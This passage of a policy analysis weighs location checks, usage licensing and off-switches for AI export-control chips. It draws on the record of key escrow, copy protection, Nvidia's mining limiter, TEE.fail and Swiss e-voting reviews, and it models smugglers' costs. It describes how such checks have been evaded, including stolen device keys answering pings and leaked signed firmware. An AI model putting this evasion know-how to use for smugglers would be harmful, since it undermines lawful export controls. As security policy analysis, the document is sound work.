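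NIST's defence of Clipper would be weaker for AI chips. NIST argued that few people would bother to attack the LEAF because they had easier ways to avoid a wiretap, such as using other encryption. A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's performance has fewer substitutes, and smugglers can make a lot of money by supplying it, so both have more reason to attack a location check than most callers had to attack Clipper. The check also depends on the chip's holder keeping the chip switched on and connected.

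The government, however, needed escrow less than it expected. Blaze notes that investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest official report at the time, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six cases. They could often find the same information unencrypted on somebody's computer. Officials looking for a smuggled chip can use inspections and informants, but these are less convenient, so a location check is harder to replace than a wiretap.

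TEA1, GEA-1 and export-grade encryption are poor analogies for a location ping. Export officials wanted those systems to be weak enough for governments to break. A government that relies on pings or usage licences wants their signatures to be strong, and so does an honest owner who doesn't want anyone to impersonate its chips. These cases do give a reason to distrust secret designs, but secrecy is less necessary for a ping than it was for Clipper. Clipper's designers hid the cipher to stop people from using it without escrow, while a ping can use a published signature method and keep only the device keys secret.

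Usage licensing and off-switches are closer than a location ping to the systems in Greece and at Juniper, where intruders turned an existing capability to their own purposes. An intruder who controlled a licensing office or an off-switch could stop lawful owners' chips, while one who controlled a location server could do little more than read or falsify its records. The record of key escrow therefore gives a government good reason to reject an off-switch and to be wary of licensing. It is a much weaker argument against a location ping, provided that reviewers test the whole system and not just the cryptography.

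## Does the record of copy protection apply to AI chips?

In one respect, copy protection is a closer precedent for AI chips than the Clipper phone is. Film studios expect some owners of a disc to attack its lock, just as governments expect some holders of AI chips to attack a location check. Most potential buyers of a Clipper phone had no reason to attack it.

Copy protection is a less exact precedent for a mandate, because governments required only a few of these schemes. Most were industry standards that manufacturers adopted under contract, and the law punished people who broke the protection. The main US statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reproduces. The act bans circumventing copy protection and selling tools for doing so. It also says that electronics makers need not design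 products to respond to any particular measure, with an exception for video recorders.

### Copying controls that the law required

In 1987, the Reagan administration proposed requiring every digital audio tape recorder sold in the United States to have a circuit that refused to record specially marked music. The format was new, and its recorders could make near-perfect copies of copies. CBS Records had designed the mark, made by removing a narrow band of frequencies from the sound. Nobody could hear a loss of quality when the record industry demonstrated the system to Congress, but the loss was obvious when the electronics industry did. The committees could not tell which demonstration was more accurate, according to the Congressional Record (1990). They asked the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, to test the system.

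The two industries paid for the study together. CBS Records supplied circuit diagrams and working devices, and the Bureau agreed to keep the company's documents confidential but to publish everything its own staff found. Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues' *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems* (1988) reports that the recorder still copied marked music on about half the tracks studied. It also wrongly refused to record 16 of 502 unmarked tracks, and some listeners could hear the mark's effect on some pieces. The Bureau's engineers bypassed the system in all five ways they tried, using simple circuits that cost about $100.

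The record industry quickly dropped the system but still threatened to sue anyone who sold the recorders, as Stereophile's *DAT: The RIAA's Position* recounts. The test was very close to what supporters of testing want for AI chips, because engineers with no stake in the outcome attacked working devices before Congress could require them, then published their findings. The case was easy, since the flaws were glaring and the equipment was cheap. Congress did not require a replacement until October 1992, but the test explains little of that delay. A bill to require a different mechanism was before Congress by 1990, when a senator warned at a hearing that it would struggle to advance that year unless the parties reached a compromise.

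The Serial Copy Management System lets people copy an original recording but not copy the copy. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 requires digital audio recorders to contain this system, an equivalent, or another system that the Secretary of Commerce certifies. The Chip Security Act would similarly have the Commerce Department decide which mechanisms are good enough. The 1992 Act also put a 2% royalty on each recorder, so copyright owners received some money for the copying that the system allowed.

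The DMCA's exception for video recorders, which took effect in 2000, required new VHS machines to respond to a signal that interferes with copying. Copyright owners may use the signal to protect a tape they sell or a pay-per-view film, but not to stop people from recording free broadcasts. This restriction is stronger than the kill-switch clause in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which does not amount to a ban.

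The last of these mandates never took effect. In November 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required digital television receivers to recognise the "broadcast flag", a code in the signal meant to stop equipment from redistributing a programme. The rule covered devices made from 1 July 2005, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. On 6 May 2005, an appeals court unanimously struck it down because the FCC had exceeded its authority (Schultz, 2005, *Broadcast Flag Regulations Overturned*). Critics had also questioned whether the flag would work, but the court ruled only on the FCC's jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*. So nobody found out how well the flag would have resisted attackers.

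### DVD encryption and HDCP

The industry schemes faced much more serious attacks. Film studios and electronics companies encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS, and later encrypted high-definition discs with one called AACS. To make players that could read the discs, a manufacturer had to license the keys and accept the license conditions. Programmers broke CSS in 1999, and anyone with a computer could then unlock a disc using only software. According to a report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), this fostered piracy.

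Intel created HDCP to protect the picture on the cable between a player and a television. It encrypts the signal and lets each device check that the other has a licence. A central authority holds one master secret and uses it to calculate a different private key for every device. When two devices connect, they exchange public numbers, and each combines the other's number with its own private key. Both get the same key, which encrypts the film.

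In 2001, when HDCP was still a proposal, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that an attacker with the keys of a few dozen devices could reconstruct the master secret. The attacker could then impersonate any device, or create new ones that no blacklist would catch. The licensing authority was selling manufacturers 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so every licensee was buying far more than an attacker needed. The published specification omitted how the authority generated keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that every possible method would be insecure. They advised the industry to abandon the scheme and use standard cryptography.

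The flaw came from an attempt to save money. HDCP's designers told the researchers that the system had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic components of a digital circuit. That ruled out the standard methods of the time, so they invented their own. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure system would have needed under 30,000 gates. A leading processor of 2001 had tens of millions, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Similarly, Clipper's checksum was too short because its designers had to fit it into a fixed space.

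Cryptography now takes up much less space on a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie's proposal for thousands of small locks in each chip, cites a circuit for a standard signature method that needs fewer than 9,000 gates. But designers of AI chips will still have to limit cost, power use and delay, and reviewers would do well to look first at whatever the designers cut to meet those limits.

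Niels Ferguson, who later helped to expose the weakness in Dual_EC, had also concluded by August 2001 that HDCP was "fatally flawed". He told IT World Canada (2001) that he would not publish his findings because he feared prosecution or a lawsuit under the DMCA. Felten had received a legal threat that spring over his results in the record industry's SDMI music challenge. The DMCA has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but a researcher must at least try to get permission first. Ferguson's silence made little difference because Crosby and colleagues published the same weakness.

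Publication made little difference either. In 2006, Felten wrote that the film industry was still relying on HDCP, and that a complete break was "virtually certain to happen in the next few years". In September 2010, somebody posted the master key online. Intel confirmed it was genuine but did not know who posted it or how they got it, according to CBS News' *Intel: Leaked Copy Protection Code is Genuine*.

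The leak ended HDCP's security but had little practical effect. Intel's spokesman said that unauthorised devices would be "difficult and costly" to make, because the technology had to go into a chip, and that copyright owners could sue their makers. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, Felten also expected consumers to notice little. He thought manufacturers would keep buying licences, because HDCP had always been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". A second version used a different design, but *Reposted: A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) said that readers probably still had the first version in their televisions.

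Outsiders found HDCP's central flaw nine years before the leak, but the companies that could have fixed it went ahead with HDCP anyway. A reader who commented on Felten's 2006 post suggested that this was because the DMCA protects even weak measures, so studios gained more from deploying one quickly than from making it secure. A chip company could be in a similar position under a location mandate. It would comply by installing an approved mechanism, and it would already have been paid for any chip that smugglers later diverted, so a good review would be of little use unless someone had to act on it.

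### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent on a graphics processor is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, miners were buying up cards that Nvidia made for video games. A card's earnings from mining Ethereum depended on how many calculations, called hashes, it could do each second. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time, so the limit also helped it keep gamers and miners as separate groups of customers.

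Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its built-in firmware protected the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The company had called the limit "unhackable", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*.

The card went on sale on 25 February. By the middle of March, Nvidia had released a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted this driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which had no expiry date. The damage was only partial because some of the other checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows,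 whereas industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia explained that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Engineers who build a restriction often need a version without it for their own tests, and in this case Nvidia released that version with a valid signature. A laboratory could have attacked the RTX 3060 before its launch and found nothing wrong, and the limit would still have failed within three weeks. For usage licensing, reviewers would need to examine both the chip and how the manufacturer signs and releases its firmware.

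In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). The firmware on these cards rejected drivers older than a certain version, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. Outside programmers overcame the limit in stages. Mining software first recovered up to 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the company NiceHash restored all of it, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports. Earlier that year, thieves had stolen about a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for its drivers and firmware. They demanded that Nvidia remove the limit and offered to sell a way around it (TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #LHR*).

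Nvidia dropped the mining limit on its RTX 30-series cards in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. PC Gamer tested the new driver and found that a card's mining speed rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

The limit may still have been useful for a while. On the later cards it held at least partly for a year, and by the time NiceHash beat it, card prices had been falling for months, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). It is hard to say whether the limit got more cards to gamers. A control on AI chips would have to last longer, since O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. But it would have some advantages. A licensed chip only has to check whether a signature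 is valid, whereas Nvidia's software had to recognise mining from the pattern of calculations. Smugglers also face criminal penalties, which miners who evaded the limit did not.

### When evasion stops paying

Once one person has an unprotected copy of a film, millions of others can download it without defeating the protection themselves, so the protection has to withstand the most skilled owner in the world. Chip controls mostly avoid this problem, because a smuggler who gets one AI chip past a check still has to get the next one past it.

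A check on AI chips can therefore work without being unbeatable, as long as beating it costs more than it brings in. For a smuggler who cares only about money, the condition is

*F*/*N* + *c* + expected penalty > gain per chip

*F* is the one-time cost of finding a way around the check, *N* is the number of chips that share that cost, and *c* is the cost of applying the method to each chip. The expected penalty per chip is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the smuggler would then lose per chip.

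In the earlier example, a method costs $5 million to find. A smuggling ring that uses it on 10,000 chips pays $500 a chip. Suppose the ring gains $10,000 from each chip and has a 5% chance of losing a chip worth $34,000, an expected penalty of $1,700. All these figures are invented except the chip's price, which is roughly what Megaspeed appears to have paid.

| | *F*/*N* | *c* | Expected penalty | Total per chip | Deterred? |
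|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class break, 10,000 chips | $500 | $100 | $1,700 | $2,300 | No |
| Class break, 100 chips | $50,000 | $100 | $1,700 | $51,800 | Yes |
| Separate laboratory work on each chip, 10,000 chips | $500 | $20,000 | $1,700 | $22,200 | Yes |

With a class break, the ring makes a profit once it handles more than about 610 chips. Making the flaw twice as hard to find would raise that to about 1,220, which would barely affect a ring that moves 10,000. But if each chip needs $20,000 of work, smuggling loses money at any scale. A review that reports only how long its experts took to break a mechanism measures *F*, but *c* is usually more important against large rings.

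A class break also brings back the studios' problem, because anyone can copy a program that unlocks a chip, even though nobody can copy the chip itself. If the first smuggler sells or publishes the method, later ones pay little or nothing towards *F*. This is roughly what happened to the mining limit. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day in profit, so halving its speed cost a miner at least $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year. Once NiceHash had broken the limit, a miner with an affected card could avoid this loss by installing its software.

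The condition also helps explain why the HDCP leak did less damage than the break of CSS. In both cases *F* had fallen to zero for everyone else. With CSS, *c* was also close to zero, and someone copying discs at home was unlikely to be sued. Using the HDCP key still required special hardware, and any company selling it would have been easy to sue. Location checks have a similar advantage, because each chip has to pass separately and resellers have businesses to lose. This advantage lasts only if smugglers cannot extract device keys cheaply and in large numbers.

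A model trained on smuggled chips is also like a film, because the company that trained it can copy the file as often as it likes. If the aim is to stop a particular model from existing, a single successful training run defeats the control. But such a run needs a great many chips. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses, so a check that kept unlocked clusters far below that size would still be worth having.

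### Why usage licensing is the closest match

Usage licensing resembles copy protection more than a location check does. To beat a location check, a smuggler must keep sending convincing replies for as long as the chip is in use, and investigators can follow up if the replies stop. An owner who has removed a licence check can run the chip in private without needing anything more from anyone, just as someone can watch a pirated film. The licensing office sees only that renewal requests have stopped, which also happens when a chip breaks.

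A smuggled chip that fails a location check still works, but a chip without a licence is useless until someone unlocks it. Licensing therefore deters smuggling more than location checks do, as long as no one has broken it, but it also gives smugglers more reason to break it.

The mechanism that regulators could introduce fastest is also the one most like Nvidia's mining limit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need to verify that firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. But the mining limit also relied on signed software, and later on a minimum driver version, and it still failed. That is a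 good reason not to assume that signatures are enough, though it does not prove that firmware licensing would fail.

A licence might also allow only a set amount of computation, which the chip would have to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the performance counters already on chips as the cheapest way to do this and the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers added those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

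Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant to raise *c*. An attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of locks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips. If the project spent all its money on 10,000 chips, each would cost $100,000 to unlock, about three times what Megaspeed appears to have paid for one. At 100,000 chips, the cost would fall to $10,000 each, which a company that could not buy the chips legally might be willing to pay. Petrie suggests mixing several types of lock in each chip, so that one flaw would not open them all.

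The key that signs licences is the equivalent of HDCP's master secret. A thief who stole it could authorise every chip it covers without attacking any of them. Licensing is safer than HDCP in one important way. HDCP's authority put a private key in every device, and the master secret could be worked out by combining those keys. In Petrie's main design, a chip holds only the issuer's public key, which can't be used to forge licences. Petrie also recommends using different signing keys for different batches of chips, so if a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, a stolen key would unlock only 50,000. Foster's plan to split the key among several countries would also make it harder to steal.

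Errors would do much more harm in a data centre than in a living room, where a television that wrongly rejects a disc only stops someone from watching a film. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a lost connection. If each lasted three days, an outage of that length at the issuing office would stop every chip, whereas Foster's six-month licences would leave much more time to recover. Short licences do let officials cut off a stolen chip sooner.

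HDCP also stayed in use after it was broken because it remained useful to the companies that controlled it, and the same could happen with chip licensing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming processors to train AI, in breach of its terms of service, and that chip companies might welcome a technical way to keep such markets separate. A company could therefore have commercial reasons to keep a licensing system that smugglers had already beaten, and lawful customers would still bear its burdens. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting what the licences may be used for, as it did with the copying signal for video recorders, and by ending the requirement if the mechanism stops working.

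## Can an AI chip keep a secret from the person who holds it?

A ping measures the distance to whatever holds the device key, which is the chip only if the key has never left it. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the key "unextractable", but GeoComply sells location technology, and the word is more a hope about what attackers can do than a test result. Scher and Thiergart think location checks would probably need better chip security than today's, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

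### What a stolen key would be worth

A smuggler with a copy of one chip's key could leave a decoy answering pings at the approved site while the chip ran somewhere else. The server would receive valid signatures after the usual delay, so the location check would pass. But each key covers only one chip, so smuggling 10,000 chips this way would require 10,000 keys.

Usage licensing can work without a secret in the chip. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts only the issuer's public key there. But if an office wants to know which chip sent a renewal request, or whether that chip runs approved firmware, the chip has to sign its response with a secret device key.

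Theft of the maker's signing key would be worse. The maker uses it to sign a certificate for each device key, which shows others that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A thief could sign certificates for chips that the maker never built. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD therefore keeps its root key in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules and uses it only to sign one further key for each processor family. A location server could also keep its own list of the public keys recorded at the factory, so that a forged certificate for a chip not on the list would be useless. IAPS also recommends a central chip registry, which it expects would make faking locations at scale much harder.

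Chips can recover from some leaks. AMD's processors calculate their signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so a firmware update produces a new key. An update doesn't help if the secret itself leaks. On one generation of AMD server processors, researchers extracted that secret using software alone, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. AMD later patched the flaw that the attack began with.

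### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how Nvidia's H100 does this from experiments, patents and the parts of its software that are public:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into tiny fuses on the chip. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
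2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. It then mixes its fused secret with measurements of that firmware, short values that change if the firmware changes, to make an attestation key.
3. A program called a verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the device identity key to Nvidia's root key. It uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
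4. The GPU sends a report of 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key. The verifier compares them with the values Nvidia supplies for approved firmware and rejects the GPU if they differ.

Nvidia built this for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company running the machine. To provide that protection, the GPU needs a trusted execution environment in the host processor, the Intel or AMD chip that runs the rest of the server, because the customer's program and the verifier both run there.

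Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have the same dependence. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe an outside party checking one report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. They found that confidential computing mode slowed a well-configured system by about 1–3% when it was running models and 10–13% when it was training them on eight GPUs, so speed is a weak objection to using the mode, at least for running models. They did not test whether the protection worked.

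### Which attacks the makers plan for

Confidential computing already treats the machine's operator as a possible opponent, which makes it a better starting point for chip controls than most commercial security. But its makers assume limits on what that opponent can do. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) promises protection against software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to make the machine unavailable.

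Those limits are reasonable for a cloud company, which would lose its customers if they caught it taking chips apart, but a smuggler who owns the machine faces no such risk. Excluding unavailability also matters, because a customer whose data is safe may tolerate an outage, whereas a location check depends on the chip continuing to respond.

Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for companies to prove facts about their AI models to regulators and customers, using an Intel processor and an H100. It assumes that the company making the claim may be dishonest, but it doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware. A government that adopted such a system for chip controls would need to reconsider that exclusion, because the company being checked would often have the hardware in its own building.

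### The results of 2025

In October 2025, academics from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments in current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack required physical access and used equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. It extracted attestation keys, which an attacker can use to sign a false statement that a protected environment exists. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on that environment, so the attack also undermined GPU attestation. A customer could receive apparently valid proof that their work was protected when it was not.

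The keys came from the host processor, so the result does not show that anyone can extract the identity key inside an Nvidia GPU. If a GPU signs its own reply to a ping and a distant server checks it, the host's keys need not be involved. But a location scheme would be vulnerable if it relied on the host processor's attestation to trust software on the host. Nvidia's location tool includes an agent that customers install themselves, as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported, so reviewers would need to establish which of its reports the GPU itself signs.

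Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access and that, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, was also outside its threat model.

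Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chipmakers' own documents partly support this objection. Nvidia promises to resist basic physical attacks, but its GPUs rely on host processors whose makers exclude from their threat models an attack that academics carried out cheaply. Intel suggests that owners can show which machines they control and therefore physically protect. That would help a bank choose a trustworthy cloud provider, but it wouldn't help an export official who suspects the owner.

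### Why extraction might still be too expensive

Payment cards are the best evidence that a small chip can keep a secret from the person holding it. Banks have issued them for decades, knowing that thieves would get some of them, and it is still difficult to copy the secret out of a modern card. Hardware security modules also resist physical attack for years. Neither is an exact precedent for an AI chip. A card's key gives access to one account until the bank cancels it, and a working AI chip in China may be worth far more to an attacker than a stolen card. A security module usually sits in a locked room, and its owner wants it to work.

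*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the protections in cards and payment terminals require space, power and design effort, and that they probably would not fit into Petrie's security blocks, which have about 40,000 transistors each. A single well-protected key store is easier to fit. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a key store with a million would use about 0.001% of them. Space is mainly a problem for designs that repeat the protected circuit thousands of times.

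Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's dense, layered packaging also makes invasive attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. If an attacker ruined one chip for every two keys extracted, at roughly $34,000 a chip, the ruined chips alone would add about $17,000 to the cost of each key, which could make smuggling unprofitable even for a large ring.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers in a similar way. In its account, companies that want to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws, while well-funded groups would physically attack selected chips. A state laboratory could take apart almost any single chip, but doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and the low cost of the equipment used in TEE.fail is a reason for caution. The paper also quotes a RAND report's finding that existing features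 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Seals, inspections and cancelled keys

A chip that isn't tamper-resistant enough to stop an attack may still be tamper-evident, meaning that the attack is hard to hide from an inspector. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that tamper-evident enclosures could be quicker and simpler to build than ones that respond to an attack, because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favors tamper evidence for treaties and compares it to nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating leave evidence.

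Someone has to look for the evidence, however, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that inspections can only be so thorough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also warns that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than firmware or a chip's logic, and that existing defences may not be good enough for agreements between rival states.

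To check where chips are, an inspector can ask to see them, which is simpler than examining seals and can reveal that a chip is missing even if a copy of its key still answers pings. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips, but its owner has sent 1,000 of them to China while copies of their keys keep answering. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The inspector would catch the owner about 96% of the time, provided the owner could not pass off other chips as the missing ones. Under CSET's plan, inspectors follow up leads from pings, but a well-copied key produces no leads, so some inspections would have to be random.

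The maker can also revoke a key that it knows is stolen. Mobile networks similarly refuse phones whose identity numbers are on a list of stolen handsets. Revocation works well for a single key because the smuggled chip then fails its check, which gives investigators a lead, although the chip keeps running. But if a whole generation's keys leak, the maker would have to reject every lawful owner's chips along with the smuggled ones. Revocation also does nothing about a theft that nobody has noticed.

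### Identifying a chip without a key

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid depending on a stored key. Tee and Happel identify GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences that affect the relative timing of a chip's parts during a calculation. In their tests on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, a single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time.

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, though, which is long for a location check. Even a 1% uncertainty in the running time, or 29 milliseconds, could add 2,900 km to the radius. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on more chips, at different temperatures and over the chips' working lives, followed by repeated attacks from red teams.

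*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines a physical fingerprint with a distance limit for rented GPUs that offer no attestation of their own. The paper presents the method as a check on cooperative hosts and acknowledges that it is not tamper-proof. Neither method is ready to replace the device key in a check on smugglers.

### What outsiders can't see

Closed documentation makes this harder to assess. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's overviews include diagrams of the GPU's security processors but don't explain most of their functions. According to a talk about the technology, one processor handles attestation, but according to Nvidia's patents, a different one does. The researchers could not determine the exact details from outside the company.

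The researchers also scanned about 4.2 million addresses through which a host can read the GPU's settings. In confidential mode, 1,042 still returned a value other than zero or an error. No public document explains what each one does, so the researchers asked Nvidia why they need to stay visible. They could not assess one of six routes by which data travels between the host and the GPU, because its software is closed. They still found weaknesses on other routes, which they reported to Nvidia.

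None of these studies tested whether the fused key can be extracted. Gu and colleagues left invasive attacks out of scope, and Tee and Happel did not demonstrate the extraction they warn of. A useful review would try to extract keys from finished GPUs and report the cost per key and the number of chips destroyed. The timing of a review matters because some flaws can be fixed only in new silicon. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers attackers as capable as states, tells buyers to specify tamper protection and attestation while a chip is being designed.

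## Does review before deployment find the serious flaws?

Suppose a government paid engineers to try to extract keys from finished GPUs before it required location checks. Whether delaying the requirement for this review is worthwhile depends on *p*, the chance that the mechanism has a serious flaw and that reviewers catch it in time to fix it. Nobody has measured *p* for an AI chip. The best evidence comes from other security products that outsiders have tried to break, some before release and some long after.

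### Swiss internet voting

Switzerland has let some citizens vote online since 2004. From 2016, four cantons used sVote, a system written by the Spanish company Scytl and offered by Swiss Post. It was certified for use by up to half of all voters. Swiss Post then proposed a new version for the whole electorate, and federal rules required a public review of the source code at that scale.

Voters were supposed to be able to trust the result without trusting the computers that produced it. The new version relied on two checks:

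1. Before an election, each voter gets a paper sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After voting online, the voter receives codes from the system and compares them with the sheet. If the voter's computer has changed the vote, the codes should not match.
2. After the election, a series of servers shuffles the encrypted votes, so that nobody can tell who cast which, and then decrypts them. Each server produces a mathematical proof that it has not changed any votes, and auditors check the proofs.

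In February 2019, the Swiss government invited hackers to attack the new version of Swiss Post's e-voting system until 24 March. About 3,200 people registered, and Swiss Post accepted 16 of their 173 reports, all of them minor. By 12 March, researchers had found a more serious flaw by reading the source code instead of attacking the running system. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees online voting, called the flaw significant, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*.

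The servers' proofs depended on certain numbers, but the system did not show where those numbers came from. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains that a dishonest server that knew a secret about the numbers could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. The paper codes had separate flaws, one of which let an infected computer submit a meaningless vote while the voter received all the right codes.

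One of the flaws was also in the certified version, which cantons had been using in binding elections. Another was in a system in New South Wales, which installed an emergency patch mid-election, according to Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*. Swiss Post withdrew both versions. Outsiders had needed only weeks with the new code to find a weakness that certification of the old version had missed. The official programme was only partly responsible for this, because Swiss Post offered the code under a non-disclosure agreement and the researchers got it from copies circulating online.

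The government then changed who arranged the examinations. Previously, the cantons or the system's operator had arranged most of them. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2021) proposed to replace certification with examinations commissioned by the Chancellery itself, and to make a bug bounty compulsory. The proposal followed a consultation with 23 academic experts, who had recommended a continuing bounty over another one-off test.

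The Swiss *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) requires independent examiners to cover the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its operation, and the protection against intruders. It also requires publication of the source code, with evidence that the programs in use were built from that code. Nvidia's mining limit shows why such evidence matters, since the limit failed when Nvidia released a driver meant for its own developers. Anyone may download the documents without registering and publish any flaws they find.

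The Chancellery hired some of the people who had broken sVote. In their March 2022 *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, Haines, Pereira and Teague found steady improvement in Swiss Post's new system but said the review was still "adding to the list of open questions rather than reducing it". Clearer documents had exposed problems that were already there. Another examiner found no serious vulnerability but would not conclude that there were none.

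Four cantons got permission to use the new system in 2023, according to Swiss Post's *Publications and source code*. Online voting had been unavailable for about four years. The gap was tolerable because the Swiss can also vote by post, but a government that withdrew location checks for four years would have little to rely on except inspections.

The review was cheap by comparison. The federal government expected to spend about 1.25 million francs in the first two years, with the examinations among the largest items, and the cantons expected to spend another 1.2 to 1.5 million on the first set of reforms. The Swiss Federal Chancellery has also ordered new examinations when the system changed. The Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* covers one that followed the addition of new servers for administrators.

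Public attacks on the new system have found little. In 2024, one hacker earned 1,500 francs for a finding and a 3,000-franc bonus for being first, according to Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024). In 2025, Swiss Post confirmed one finding, which did not affect security, and paid 500 francs. In July 2026, it received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). The most serious of the six could have disrupted the voting server but could not have altered any votes.

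Attackers used 5,479 internet addresses in 2026, up from 2,600 in 2025. The larger number of people looking is one likely reason they found more flaws, although changes to the software could also explain the increase. If some of the six flaws already existed in 2025, attackers found less that year partly because they didn't search hard enough.

In March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 online votes because it was unable to decrypt them. The canton blamed a USB stick, which was not part of Swiss Post's system, according to *Incident de Bale Ville examen des processus et definition de mesures* (2026). Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into possible electoral fraud, and Basel suspended its online voting trial, Swissinfo reported. Five other cantons still planned to expand online voting in November, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus*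 (2026).

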